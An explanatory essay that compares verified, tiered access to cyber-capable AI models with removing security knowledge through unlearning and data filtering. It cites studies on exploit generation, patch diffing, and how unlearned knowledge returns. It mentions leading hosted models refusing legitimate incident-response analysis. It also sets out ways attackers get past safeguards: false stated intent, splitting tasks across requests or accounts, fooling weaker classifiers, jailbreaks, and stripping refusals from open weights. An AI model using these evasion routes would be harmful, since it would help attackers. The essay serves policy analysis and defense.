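# Verified access to cyber-capable AI models, compared with removing security knowledge

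## Why defenders and attackers need the same security knowledge

Under verified access, a developer lets people use an AI model's restricted capabilities after checking their identity, work or institution. In computer security, these capabilities are finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. Language models now do both well. Attackers want these capabilities so they can break into software, and defenders want them so they can repair it first. A developer who wants to help defenders without helping attackers can build a model that lacks the capabilities, block risky requests from everyone, or keep the capabilities and offer them only to verified users.

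The choice between verifying access and removing knowledge is difficult because defenders and attackers need mostly the same knowledge. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security, and an exploit is working code, or a method, that uses the vulnerability to break in. A defender has to understand what goes wrong to repair a vulnerability, and that understanding is also part of what an attacker needs to develop an exploit. Knowledge that has both legitimate and harmful uses is called dual-use knowledge.

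### The life of one flaw

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the handling of a flaw into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, helps the people who find flaws work with the companies that have to fix them.

Suppose hospitals use a program called Lettertray, whose source code is public, to receive scanned letters from patients. Each file begins with a number giving its length, and Lettertray copies that many bytes into a space that holds 4,096 without checking whether they fit. If that number is over 4,096, the extra bytes spill into neighboring memory, and someone who chooses those bytes carefully may be able to run their own commands on the hospital's server.

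An independent researcher who wants Lettertray fixed can give its code to a model and ask where the program could write outside its own memory. An attacker can download the same code and ask the same question. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at the AI company Anthropic used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to search for vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. The model reported a serious memory flaw after twenty minutes. Over two weeks it found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated as high-severity. A criminal who ran the same search first could have used those flaws before Mozilla knew of them. Attacking through a vulnerability before its public disclosure is called zero-day exploitation.

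The suspected flaw may not be a vulnerability, because another part of Lettertray might reject overlong files before they reach the faulty line. To check, the researcher asks the model for the smallest file that crashes the program, and sends that file to Lettertray's maintainers with the report. Such a demonstration is called a proof of concept. The attacker wants one too, to confirm that the flaw can be reached before building on it. Maintainers have good reason to insist on this evidence. Mozilla's engineers told the Anthropic team that minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches made its reports trustworthy.

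*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI models, uses a real flaw in the programming language PHP to distinguish a proof of concept from an exploit. The flaw is listed as CVE-2016-5399 in the international record of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, or CVEs. Analysis explains that poor error handling in one PHP function can lead to a write outside the permitted memory. A proof of concept makes PHP crash under a memory-checking tool, while an exploit gives the attacker a command line on somebody else's server.

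The amount of work needed to turn a proof of concept into an exploit varies from flaw to flaw. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts grade proofs of concept on a four-step scale, with higher grades meaning less work left for an attacker. They then asked two models to write exploits with and without the proofs of concept. At the third grade, having the proof of concept raised one model's successes from 14 of 24 to 17, and the other's from 11 to 18. At the top grade, the first model's successes rose from 15 of 27 to 26. A top-grade proof of concept is more or less an exploit, so a rule such as "allow proofs of concept, forbid exploits" would let some exploits through.

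Lettertray's maintainers now have to decide how urgent the repair is. The crash might be a nuisance, or it might let a stranger read patient records. One way to find out is to try, so they ask the model to turn the crash into an exploit against a test server with a planted secret on it. The attacker asks for an exploit too, and can also describe the target as a test server. Estimating the danger without trying is not always reliable. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, went from an ordinary account to full control of a Windows machine through a flaw that Microsoft had marked "Exploitation Unlikely".

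Next, the maintainers ask the model to write a patch. They check that the file that caused the crash no longer does, and that ordinary letters still arrive. They can reuse the test exploit here, which should succeed against the old version and fail against the new one. Then they publish the patch and a CVE record so that hospitals know to install it.

A security patch can reveal a flaw to attackers who didn't know about it. Anyone can compare the old code with the new, see which lines changed and work backward to the mistake, a technique known as patch diffing. An attacker can therefore ask the model what the patch fixed and how to trigger the old behavior. A hospital's security team may well ask the same questions when deciding whether to install the patch tonight or next month.

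The time attackers needed to turn a patch into a working attack used to protect the hospital. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch, and when the security firm Mandiant looked at 25 such flaws in 2020, it found that attackers had needed a month or more to exploit 16 of them. Xiao and colleagues tested how much of that time is left by giving Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs from web pages. The model produced crashes for 14 and working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour. The fixes had been in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before users got them in a release. Xiao and colleagues ran the engine on its own rather than inside the full browser. A real attacker must also find targets and reach them unnoticed, so the hour covers only one step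 of an attack, though that step used to be the slow one.

The flaw stays dangerous until the hospital installs the patch. Even Windows Autopatch, a fairly quick service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the machines in a fleet, and forces a restart only on day 11. Medical devices often wait longer because they have fixed maintenance windows. The number of patches also slows people down. Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities in July 2026, a record, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). The requests begin to differ only at this last stage. The hospital asks which of its servers still run the old Lettertray and what an attempted break-in would look like in the logs, while the attacker asks which servers on the internet still run it and how to stay out of the logs.

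### Jobs that need offensive knowledge

Software maintainers meet attack methods now and then. Other people work with them every day.

Penetration testers break into a system at its owner's request to find weak points before an attacker does. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre defines this work in *CHECK penetration testing* as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". Under the center's CHECK scheme, approved companies test the systems of government departments and operators of critical infrastructure. A tester might ask a model for a working exploit, a way to get from one compromised machine to the next, or a convincing fake login page.

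According to *Malware Analyst's Job Description*, malware analysts usually reconstruct how a harmful program works from its compiled form, and employers may ask them to document what it can do, how it spreads and which signatures would reveal its presence. An analyst who wants a model's help has to give it live malware and ask how the program works, and the malware's author would make the same request when looking for a bug.

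Incident responders come in after a break-in. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes their job as confirming that an incident has happened, gathering evidence, limiting the damage, finding the cause and restoring operations. Much of the evidence consists of the intruder's commands and code, and a responder needs to know what that code and those commands did and would have done next. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, turned to open-weight models during an intrusion in July 2026 because the leading hosted models refused this kind of analysis.

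Bug bounty researchers, many of whom work alone, look for flaws in other people's products and are paid for reporting them. In July 2026, American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published joint advice for companies that receive such reports, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). It recommends letting researchers imitate real attackers' methods, as long as they exploit a flaw no further than needed to confirm it. It also advises companies not to make participation depend on nationality or age, and to consider accepting anonymous reports, practices that fit poorly with identity checks for access to AI models.

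Permission separates all these people from criminals. The legal definition of an incident that Nelson and colleagues quote also requires that the act endanger information or a system "without lawful authority". A penetration tester gets that authority from a contract and a bounty researcher gets it from the company's published policy, but neither document is part of the request that reaches the model.

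### What a developer can do

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) uses the term "dual-use dilemma" for the problem developers face. The same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks and why, and the developer has to decide whether to answer without knowing either. The developer can make a mistake by turning away a legitimate user (over-refusal) or by helping a harmful one (under-refusal). Users can explain why they are asking, but a liar can give the same explanation. An attacker can also split a plainly harmful task into questions that each look ordinary.

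One response is capability removal, which is any change to a model's training or weights that aims to make it unable to do a task for any user. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. In data filtering, the developer leaves some texts out of the training data, such as those that explain how to write exploits. In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further to suppress the unwanted knowledge. If either method works, the model can't help with the task no matter who asks or how they phrase the request, so Lettertray's maintainers and the attacker both lose its help.

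The developer can instead keep the knowledge in the model and refuse certain requests that the model could carry out. Some refusals come from training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Others come from a safety classifier, or filter, a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks or reroutes those it judges risky. Filters account for most refusals of cyber requests to leading commercial models. Saebo and colleagues recorded 5,614 refusals from seven such models. In 99.5% of cases, the provider's filter had stopped the work or handed it to another model, and in the rest the model itself declined. This matters because a company can switch a filter off for one customer without retraining the model.

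Verified access makes use of this by attaching the check to the user's account. The filter still sorts requests, but how the system handles a risky one depends on what the account holder has shown about themselves. In Wybitul's version, experts divide sensitive material into categories and set a requirement for each. An ordinary identity check, which costs under two dollars a user, might open the moderate categories, and a professional certificate the dangerous ones. Banks and other sellers call establishing who a customer is before serving them a know-your-customer (KYC) check. When a developer offers several levels of verified access, each with its own entry requirements and permitted uses, each level is called an access tier. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programs of this general kind.

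Verified access is thus refusal with exceptions, and it has the same weaknesses as the filter it relies on. If the classifier mistakes an attacker's request for a harmless one, nobody checks the account. The exceptions also have to reach many people. In the Lettertray case, the independent researcher, the maintainers and the hospital's security team each needed help at a different stage, and only the hospital is an institution that a developer could easily look up.

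Developers can combine verified access with knowledge removal by training one model without security knowledge for the public and another with it for verified users. Wybitul considers this arrangement robust, because users cannot extract knowledge the public model lacks, but impractical if a company would have to maintain dozens of variants for different fields. Separating only security knowledge from the rest would require far fewer variants.

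### Hosted and open-weight models

All of this depends on requests passing through computers that the developer or a partner controls. This is the case with a hosted model, where the weights stay on those computers and the operator can filter requests, look up the account that sent them and close it.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and modify them outside the developer's control. A model running on the user's own machine has no account to check, and no filter unless the user installs one. Saebo and colleagues sent 1,290 requests to each of three open-weight models. GLM 5.3 refused none, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten. All ten of MiMo's refusals came from the filter of the company that hosted it for the test, so a person who downloaded the weights would not have encountered them.

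Trained refusals are part of a model's released weights, but users can remove them by altering the model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports tests of an open model both as intended for release and in versions with the refusals removed. Neither the release version nor the altered versions gave useful information on dual-use and military topics in the cases examined. This is reassuring about the release, but it doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or merely failed to produce it.

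Capability removal also stays in effect when the weights are copied, and users can't simply switch it off. Anyone who wants the missing skill has to train it back in, and only experiments can show how hard that is. Removal is therefore the main protection available to a developer who publishes weights. A developer who hosts a model can choose between removal and verified access, but only while it controls the weights. Someone who steals them gets the security knowledge without the account checks, which run on the developer's servers.

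A company's check on users applies only to its own models. An attacker or defender whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can try a downloadable model instead. Checking the users of a hosted model should therefore be judged by whether it stops enough attackers and admits enough defenders to do better than removing the knowledge or refusing everyone. That comparison has to account for what both groups can get elsewhere and which defenders never pass the check.

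## Arguments for and against checking users instead of removing knowledge

Wybitul's argument for checking users begins with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine developer needs to know this, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies don't recognize it. As with the request for a file that crashes Lettertray, the wording doesn't show which of them is asking. Wybitul calls the area between plainly harmless and plainly harmful requests the grey zone.

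Developers often train models to consider what users say about themselves, but criminals can lie. Protecting a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick it into breaking its rules, doesn't solve this, because a model can follow its rules exactly and still help a criminal who lies convincingly. Wybitul concludes that developers need information about users that is hard to fake, such as a government ID or a professional certificate.

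Verifying a fact about a person doesn't reveal what they intend. A tester with a genuine certificate, for example, can attack a former employer. Wybitul expects a cheap identity check mainly to leave a trail for investigators and to deter people who don't want to be found. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a later proposal, gives a similar reason for adding identity checks as models become more capable: they make someone identifiable accountable for how people use the models. Identity checks do little to stop attackers who use stolen accounts or live where nobody will prosecute them.

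### Wybitul's system

The proposed system refuses grey-zone requests by default and allows them one category at a time. Experts draw up the categories by breaking a sensitive field into pieces of knowledge and judging how often people use each piece for harmless and harmful purposes. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, involves obtaining it, cultivating it, purifying it and running specialized equipment. Wybitul points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already does something similar by listing the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. In security, the pieces might be finding a flaw, proving it by causing a crash, writing an exploit and moving to another machine.

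While the model is answering, the system checks whether the answer falls into a restricted category. A separate classifier can do this today, but to keep answers fast, developers often use one weaker than the model it monitors, and attackers can exploit the difference. Wybitul therefore suggests putting each field's knowledge into an expert module, a small part of the network that switches on only when an answer needs it. Switching on the module would trigger the account check. An attacker who kept the module off would also lose the knowledge inside it.

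Wybitul had not tested this idea. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built something close to it, with removable modules for cybersecurity and three other fields. The operator chooses which modules to run for which users. In models of up to five billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as never training on its material. Leading models are far larger, and Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

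If the classifier is confident that an answer belongs to a restricted category, the system refuses and shows the user which check would unlock the answer. If the classifier is unsure, the system might let the model answer but keep fuller logs and review the answer before the user sees it. Users who repeatedly break the rules would face tighter limits.

Wybitul argues that checks can be a "strict improvement" on refusals. If a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users can either accept the refusal or get verified. This is better for users as long as the developer doesn't start flagging more requests because verification is available. The effect on safety is less clear, because any attacker who passes the check gets help that a refusal would have denied. Wybitul responds that verification should be strict enough to deter "the overwhelming majority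 of adversaries", but the rest could still do a lot of harm with a capable enough model.

Adding a check where a model now answers freely makes access harder for legitimate users. Using a dataset of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, Wybitul estimates that even a system that required verification for every pathogen biology question would affect only 0.85% of requests. An equally broad system for cybersecurity would affect many more, since ordinary programming often involves passwords, memory limits and network connections.

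### Differential access

Wybitul asks which requests need a check. Another proposal, differential access, deals with which defenders should have a capability and how to get it to them. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) describe the aim as making the gap between defenders and attackers as wide as possible. They coined the term "differential access" in a 2025 report, which offers developers three approaches.

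Under the most open approach, promoting access, a developer makes a capability widely available, perhaps by publishing the weights, and helps defenders adopt it. Managing access means giving different users different levels of access. In the report's example, a major maker of operating systems gets the model with minimal safeguards. A vetted security researcher can develop proof-of-concept exploits but can't get a detailed plan for attacking a particular target, and everyone else has the ordinary safeguards. Denying access by default limits the model to a few carefully vetted users. The report reserves this for extreme cases, such as a model that would give poorly resourced hackers the abilities of a state. Even then, the report recommends helping defenders. The model's operator could attack their systems at their request and tell them what it found, without letting them use the model.

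The choice depends mainly on how capable the model is. The report recommends a scale from the UK AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skills of a well-resourced state). A model is rated by its highest score, so one that scores 2 in one area of security and 5 in another counts as a 5. The developer then considers its goals, how much society depends on each defender, whether that defender can use the model safely, and what people can get elsewhere. Once open-weight models are as good as the developer's own, restricting access achieves little, and promoting access may help defenders more.

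Any scheme that favors competent users serves hospitals and water utilities poorly, because many of them have few security staff even though much depends on them. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that many defenders of critical infrastructure lack the resources, expertise or trust to use AI for defense. Approving a hospital's application therefore does not by itself make the hospital safer. Ee and Kraprayoon compare managed access to a pandemic lockdown, which gains time without curing anyone. They want governments to pay for tools built for such organizations and for engineers to install them.

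Differential access can also include removing knowledge. The 2025 report suggests giving defenders a version of the model that lacks dangerous knowledge of other fields, such as biology. A dishonest employee at an approved company could then misuse only the security knowledge.

### A break-even calculation

Whether checking users works better than removing knowledge depends on how much of the benefit reaches defenders, how much help attackers get despite the checks, and what attackers could do without the model. The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate this. It assumes that removal works perfectly, so neither defenders nor attackers get any help from the model.

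Let *D* be the value defenders would get from full access, and *f* the share of defenders admitted, on the assumption that the value rises in proportion. Let *A* be the harm attackers would do with full access, and *e* the share of their use that passes the gate. Finally, let *s* be the share of the harm that they could do anyway with substitutes, such as open-weight models. Verified access is better than removal when

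*f* × *D* > *e* × (1 − *s*) × *A*

Suppose *D* is 100, *f* is 0.6, *A* is 400 and *s* is 0.5. The left side is then 60 and the right side is 200 × *e*, so they are equal when *e* is 0.3. Verified access is therefore better if the gate stops more than 70% of attackers' use, even though attackers with full access would do four times as much harm as defenders with full access would do good.

The result depends heavily on *s*. If attackers have no substitutes, the break-even point falls to 0.15, and the gate has to stop more than 85% of their use. If substitutes let attackers do three-quarters of the harm, the break-even point rises to 0.6. At *s* = 0.85, a gate that stopped nobody would break even. Just Security argues that restricting Claude Mythos may slow the spread of similar capabilities but will not prevent it. If so, *s* rises over time for any given model, which is a reason to start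 with a strict gate and relax it later.

But the formula applies this discount only to attackers, and defenders can use open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did during the intrusion into its systems. If substitutes provide the same share of defenders' benefit as of attackers' harm, both sides of the formula shrink equally, *s* cancels out, and the break-even point is 0.15 whatever attackers can find elsewhere. The argument that "they'll get it anyway" therefore supports verified access only if substitutes help attackers more than defenders. They may well do so, since a criminal can start using a downloaded model the same evening, while a hospital has to approve it, secure it and find someone to run it.

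The formula also leaves out the damage that removal does to ordinary work. A model without knowledge of how attackers exploit memory errors may be worse at writing code that avoids those errors. If this made the model worth 20 units less to everyone else, the benefit of verified access would total 80 units, and the break-even point would rise to 0.4. Imperfect removal would also strengthen the case for verified access, because attackers would recover some of the missing knowledge.

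The risk of stolen weights strengthens the case for removal. Suppose a gate lets through only 10% of attackers' use, but there is a 20% chance that someone steals the weights and posts them online for every attacker to download. The expected value of *e* is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.28, just under the original break-even point of 0.3. With a 25% chance of theft, it is 0.325, and removal is better. A thief who kept the weights private would do less damage, but a developer still can't judge its gate without considering the security of its servers.

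Verified access looks better when the alternative is refusing everyone rather than removing knowledge. Attackers who can fool the filter get through under either policy, so the value to defenders has to outweigh only the harm done by people the account check wrongly admits.

### Surveillance

Verified access links a person's legal identity to what they ask the model. This is a particular problem in security, where a penetration tester's prompts may describe the vulnerabilities in a client's network. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks.

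According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on this data and shares it only with its fraud prevention partners or when the law requires it. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that some users objected anyway.

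Monitoring users' requests often reveals more than checking their identity. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI platforms, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's cloud service has a 60-day monitoring tier for dual-use contexts, which applies to designated models, including Claude Mythos. OpenAI also offers a option to retain no data, but a developer that keeps no logs will find it harder to notice when an approved user turns to crime.

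In response, Wybitul proposes clear privacy rules and analysis tools that protect individual users' privacy. Developers can also limit the checks to people who want restricted capabilities. These measures reduce the privacy problem but don't eliminate it, because a court can still demand whatever records exist. Removal has an advantage here, since a developer that has removed the knowledge needs no such records. The privacy problem lowers *f* in the break-even calculation because some defenders will forgo access rather than identify themselves.

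### Requests split into innocent parts

Attackers can split a harmful task into smaller questions. Wybitul answers that default refusal covers those questions too, so attackers need real credentials rather than clever wording. This works when the parts are unusual, as they often are in virology. In security, however, the parts may be requests to explain a function, list the places where a program frees memory or write code that sends a certain packet. Requiring verification for these would mean requiring it for much of programming. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs.

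Accounts help here because a developer can look at one user's requests together over weeks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) compare this to banking. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split theirs across days or accounts, and the law then made this a crime. They suggest that AI developers similarly penalize attempts to evade monitoring. An attacker can still spread the parts of a task over several accounts, or take the most suspicious parts to an open-weight model.

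This objection also applies to removal. If the developer removes only knowledge of how to write exploits, an attacker can still ask for the ordinary programming steps and combine them into an exploit. If the developer also removes knowledge of those steps, the model stops being useful to programmers.

### Power in the hands of developers

Companies that check users also decide who gets an advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as a new center of power because they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm that one of them turns away may have to compete with a firm it admitted.

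Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the same worry about governments. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. Three days later Amazon told the White House about a jailbreak, and the government barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic found the rule too complex to apply and withdrew both models for everyone. The Stimson Center suspects that politics played a part, since the government and Anthropic had recently clashed over military use of Claude. Whatever the motive, defenders who relied on the models lost them because of a rule about other people. The center would rather spend money and attention on faster patching and stronger systems, though it grants that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

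The digital-rights group EFF argues that keeping the public from the best AI threatens freedom of expression "without making us any safer", and recalls its fight in the 1990s against US export controls on encryption software. That precedent fits only partly, because encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, while a working exploit is a tool for breaking into someone else's computer.

A developer that removes security knowledge from a model also exercises power over its users, who can't appeal for access. But it treats all users alike, so no company gains an advantage over its rivals by being on good terms with the developer. The objection to the developer's power is therefore strongest when the developer chooses its users privately and without explanation. Publishing the criteria and allowing appeals would partly address this objection. So would having an independent body accredit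 security experts, as the 2025 report suggests, since a developer might otherwise be judging its own competitors. None of these measures would protect users if a government ordered the whole service to close.

### Harm that cannot be undone

The break-even calculation uses averages, which can hide a small chance of disaster. A figure of 400 for *A* might consist of 100 units of harm from ordinary cybercrime plus a 1% chance of an attack that causes 30,000 units. The result would be the same if all 400 units came from ordinary crime, but many people would reject the gamble. Shah and colleagues argue that severe harms call for precaution because developers can't wait for them to happen before responding.

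Precaution doesn't always favor removing knowledge. Patients may die after an intrusion that a hospital could have prevented with a model that knew more about security, and that harm is permanent too. A developer that hosts its model can be cautious without giving up every benefit to defenders. It can deny access by default, start with very few users, watch what they do and withdraw access if something goes wrong.

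A developer can't check who uses a model once its weights have left the developer's servers. To prevent theft, Shah and colleagues recommend giving as few employees as possible access to the weights, and eventually keeping the weights encrypted even while the model runs. Removing dangerous knowledge from every model would also limit the harm from theft, but they warn that it could make the models useless to legitimate researchers. They also describe keeping a version with that knowledge only for approved users. This would leave the developer with fewer dangerous copies to guard.

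If a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers will have them too, so Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dangerous modules first. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes keeping the restricted abilities in the published weights but locking them with a secret key. Approved users would apply the key to change a small part of the model and unlock those abilities. A hospital could then run the full model on its own machines. But if anyone leaked the key, it would unlock every copy locked with it, and the developer couldn't recall those copies.

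How well removal protects against misuse depends on how hard it is to restore the knowledge. Shah and colleagues consider removal complete when restoring a skill is as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it. Partial removal can still be worthwhile in a hosted model, since the developer controls whether users can train it further. Someone who has the weights can train the model freely, so removal gives very little protection if a few hours of training would reverse it.

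## Laboratory experiments in removing security knowledge

Experiments suggest that teaching a model something it never learned is harder than recovering knowledge that a developer suppressed later. However, most of the evidence comes from experiments on medical knowledge, and from models far too small to find a flaw in a browser. The experiments on security measure how well a model answers questions or predicts text, which doesn't show whether it can break into a computer.

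### Unlearning and the WMDP questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provided a public test for research on unlearning dangerous knowledge, which had long lacked one. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the questions are a proxy because a public test of the most dangerous knowledge would spread it. The security questions cover intermediate skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program operates from its compiled form). They leave out harmless general facts, such as what ransomware is, and the most dangerous material, such as how to attack a power grid. The idea is that a model without the intermediate skills couldn't manage the most dangerous tasks either.

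The security questions cover four stages of an attack: gathering information about the target, finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, using the exploit, and working inside the system afterward. Some require the model to explain what a piece of code does, and others to interpret a network packet or say what a well-known security tool is for. A few involve very simple exploits.

The same paper introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads. The developer needs "forget" texts, such as descriptions of attacks, and "retain" texts about everything else. The developer then trains the finished model further to reduce this quantity, called a loss:

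*L* = ‖*h*(forget) − *c* × *u*‖² + *α* × ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

*h* is the activation at a chosen layer of the model being trained, and *h*₀ is the activation at the same layer of an untouched copy. The bars and the square together denote squared distance. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains that *u* is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, and *c* sets how far along it the target lies. *α* sets the weight given to the retain texts.

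Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If a text about exploits produces (3, 1) and the random target is (6, 8), the first term is 3² + 7², or 58. Training lowers it by moving the activation toward the target. If an ordinary text produced (2, 5) in the original model and now produces (2, 6), the distance in the second term is 1, and training moves the activation back toward (2, 5). By the end of training, the later layers receive much the same meaningless numbers for any text about attacks, which gives them little information to use. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant, AdapRMU, that adjusts *c* to the size of the activations on the forget texts.

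RMU substantially lowered scores on the WMDP questions and mostly preserved scores on general tests. Li and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge with adversarial prompts and simple probes of the activations, but failed. They warned that unlearning security knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers, so they suggested combining it with a form of verified access, in which approved users, such as security professionals, would get the original model.

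### Why the knowledge comes back

Later researchers found that further training quickly restores much of what unlearning appears to remove. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed work published from 2023 to mid-2026 and found no method that reliably achieves true forgetting, which they define as producing a model equivalent to one that never saw the material. They conclude that tests such as WMDP can show that a model has stopped expressing some knowledge, but can't certify that the knowledge is gone.

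In some experiments, training a model on different facts from the same field brought back the ones it had supposedly forgotten, so it must still have held them in some form. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, offer an explanation. A model can become less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris by forgetting that fact, but also because its general concept of a capital has weakened. When they unlearned the fact about Paris, the change affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as it affected the Paris fact. Further training on any text about capitals repairs the general concept, which also restores the fact about Paris.

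Their own method, CIR, first filters out patterns that many texts share, so that its changes to the model mainly affect what is specific to the unwanted fact. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, using facts behind 203 of the WMDP security questions. After they tried to restore the knowledge, CIR's reduction in accuracy was over 30 times that of the best rival method.

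That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the rival methods kept almost none of their gains. The attempt to restore the knowledge also used facts other than those in the test, whereas someone who has the missing facts can teach them to the model directly. Still, CIR weakens the claim that unlearning is always easy to reverse, at least for separate facts. But finding flaws in unfamiliar code is a skill that may not break down into a list of facts a developer could remove one by one.

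### Attack skills and ordinary computing

The experiment with the two capitals suggests that removing attack knowledge could damage related knowledge that programmers need. Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* with a question set called UNCD-Cyber. About 34,000 of its questions cover techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, and about 2,000 cover ordinary computer science. To choose texts for the unlearning, the team had a language model score reports about real attacks by how much they dealt with offensive operations. The highest-scoring reports became the forget texts, the lowest-scoring ones became the retain texts, and the team discarded the rest. This probably made the task easier than it would be in practice, where much of the useful material mixes offensive content with other information.

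They applied eight unlearning methods to two models. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of them on Llama-3-8B. Gradient ascent trains a model to get worse at predicting the forget texts, and negative preference optimization is a gentler variant. In the versions marked "with retain texts", the model also trained normally on those texts.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Attack techniques | Computer science | General knowledge |
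|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 57.2% | 62.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 13.9% | 16.0% | 28.6% |
| Gradient ascent with retain texts | 16.8% | 30.2% | 59.8% |
| Negative preference optimization with retain texts | 50.1% | 55.3% | 60.0% |
| RMU | 58.7% | 56.6% | 61.1% |

Gradient ascent with retain texts hardly changed the model's general knowledge but cut its computer science score by almost half. A developer who checked only general knowledge would have thought the removal was precise. The damaged areas included data structures and computer organization, which deal with how programs and machines arrange and store data. Lettertray's maintainers need this knowledge to understand why an overlong file overwrites neighboring memory.

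The gentler methods did little damage to computer science knowledge but left most of the attack knowledge in place. RMU barely changed Llama-3-8B but lowered Mistral-7B's scores by ten points on attack techniques and nine on general knowledge. None of the eight methods brought the attack score near chance on either model without a large drop in computer science scores.

These results don't prove that the two kinds of knowledge can't be separated, because gradient ascent is an imprecise method and some of these models had become bad at writing anything. But they fit the Lettertray case, in which the researcher and the attacker ask the same question about the same line of code.

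### Leaving material out of the training data

Data filtering removes unwanted material before training, so the knowledge doesn't have to be removed from a finished model. A document-level filter scores each web page or article and drops those that deal too much with the unwanted subject. A token-level filter works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. If a long article on managing memory in the programming language C includes one paragraph on how attackers exploit mistakes, a token-level filter can remove just that paragraph, while a document-level filter has to keep or drop the whole article.

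Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two approaches. They tried to remove medical knowledge and keep biology, because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. In one version of token filtering, the medical words stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaces the words.

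The largest model trained with document filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. Token filtering with placeholders reduced that fraction to less than one seven-thousandth. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering was also ten times more resistant to later training than a leading unlearning method. It did not make the models harder to control, and after training in refusals, models with token filtering declined medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This eases the worry that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to recognize and refuse questions about it.

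All these results concern medicine, and there is good reason to doubt that they apply to security. Medical writing is full of drug names, diseases and anatomical terms that a filter can pick out. The dangerous line in a program may be an ordinary instruction to copy data, and its safety can depend on a check elsewhere in the code. Even if a filter removed articles about exploits, a model might still learn much of the relevant knowledge from millions of ordinary programs and their bug fixes.

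### Training against the unwanted subject

Filtering does not directly train a model in how to handle the missing subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added training against that subject. They also used medicine as a substitute for dangerous knowledge, and trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters from scratch. They first removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the most medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. This added about 2% to the number of training steps.

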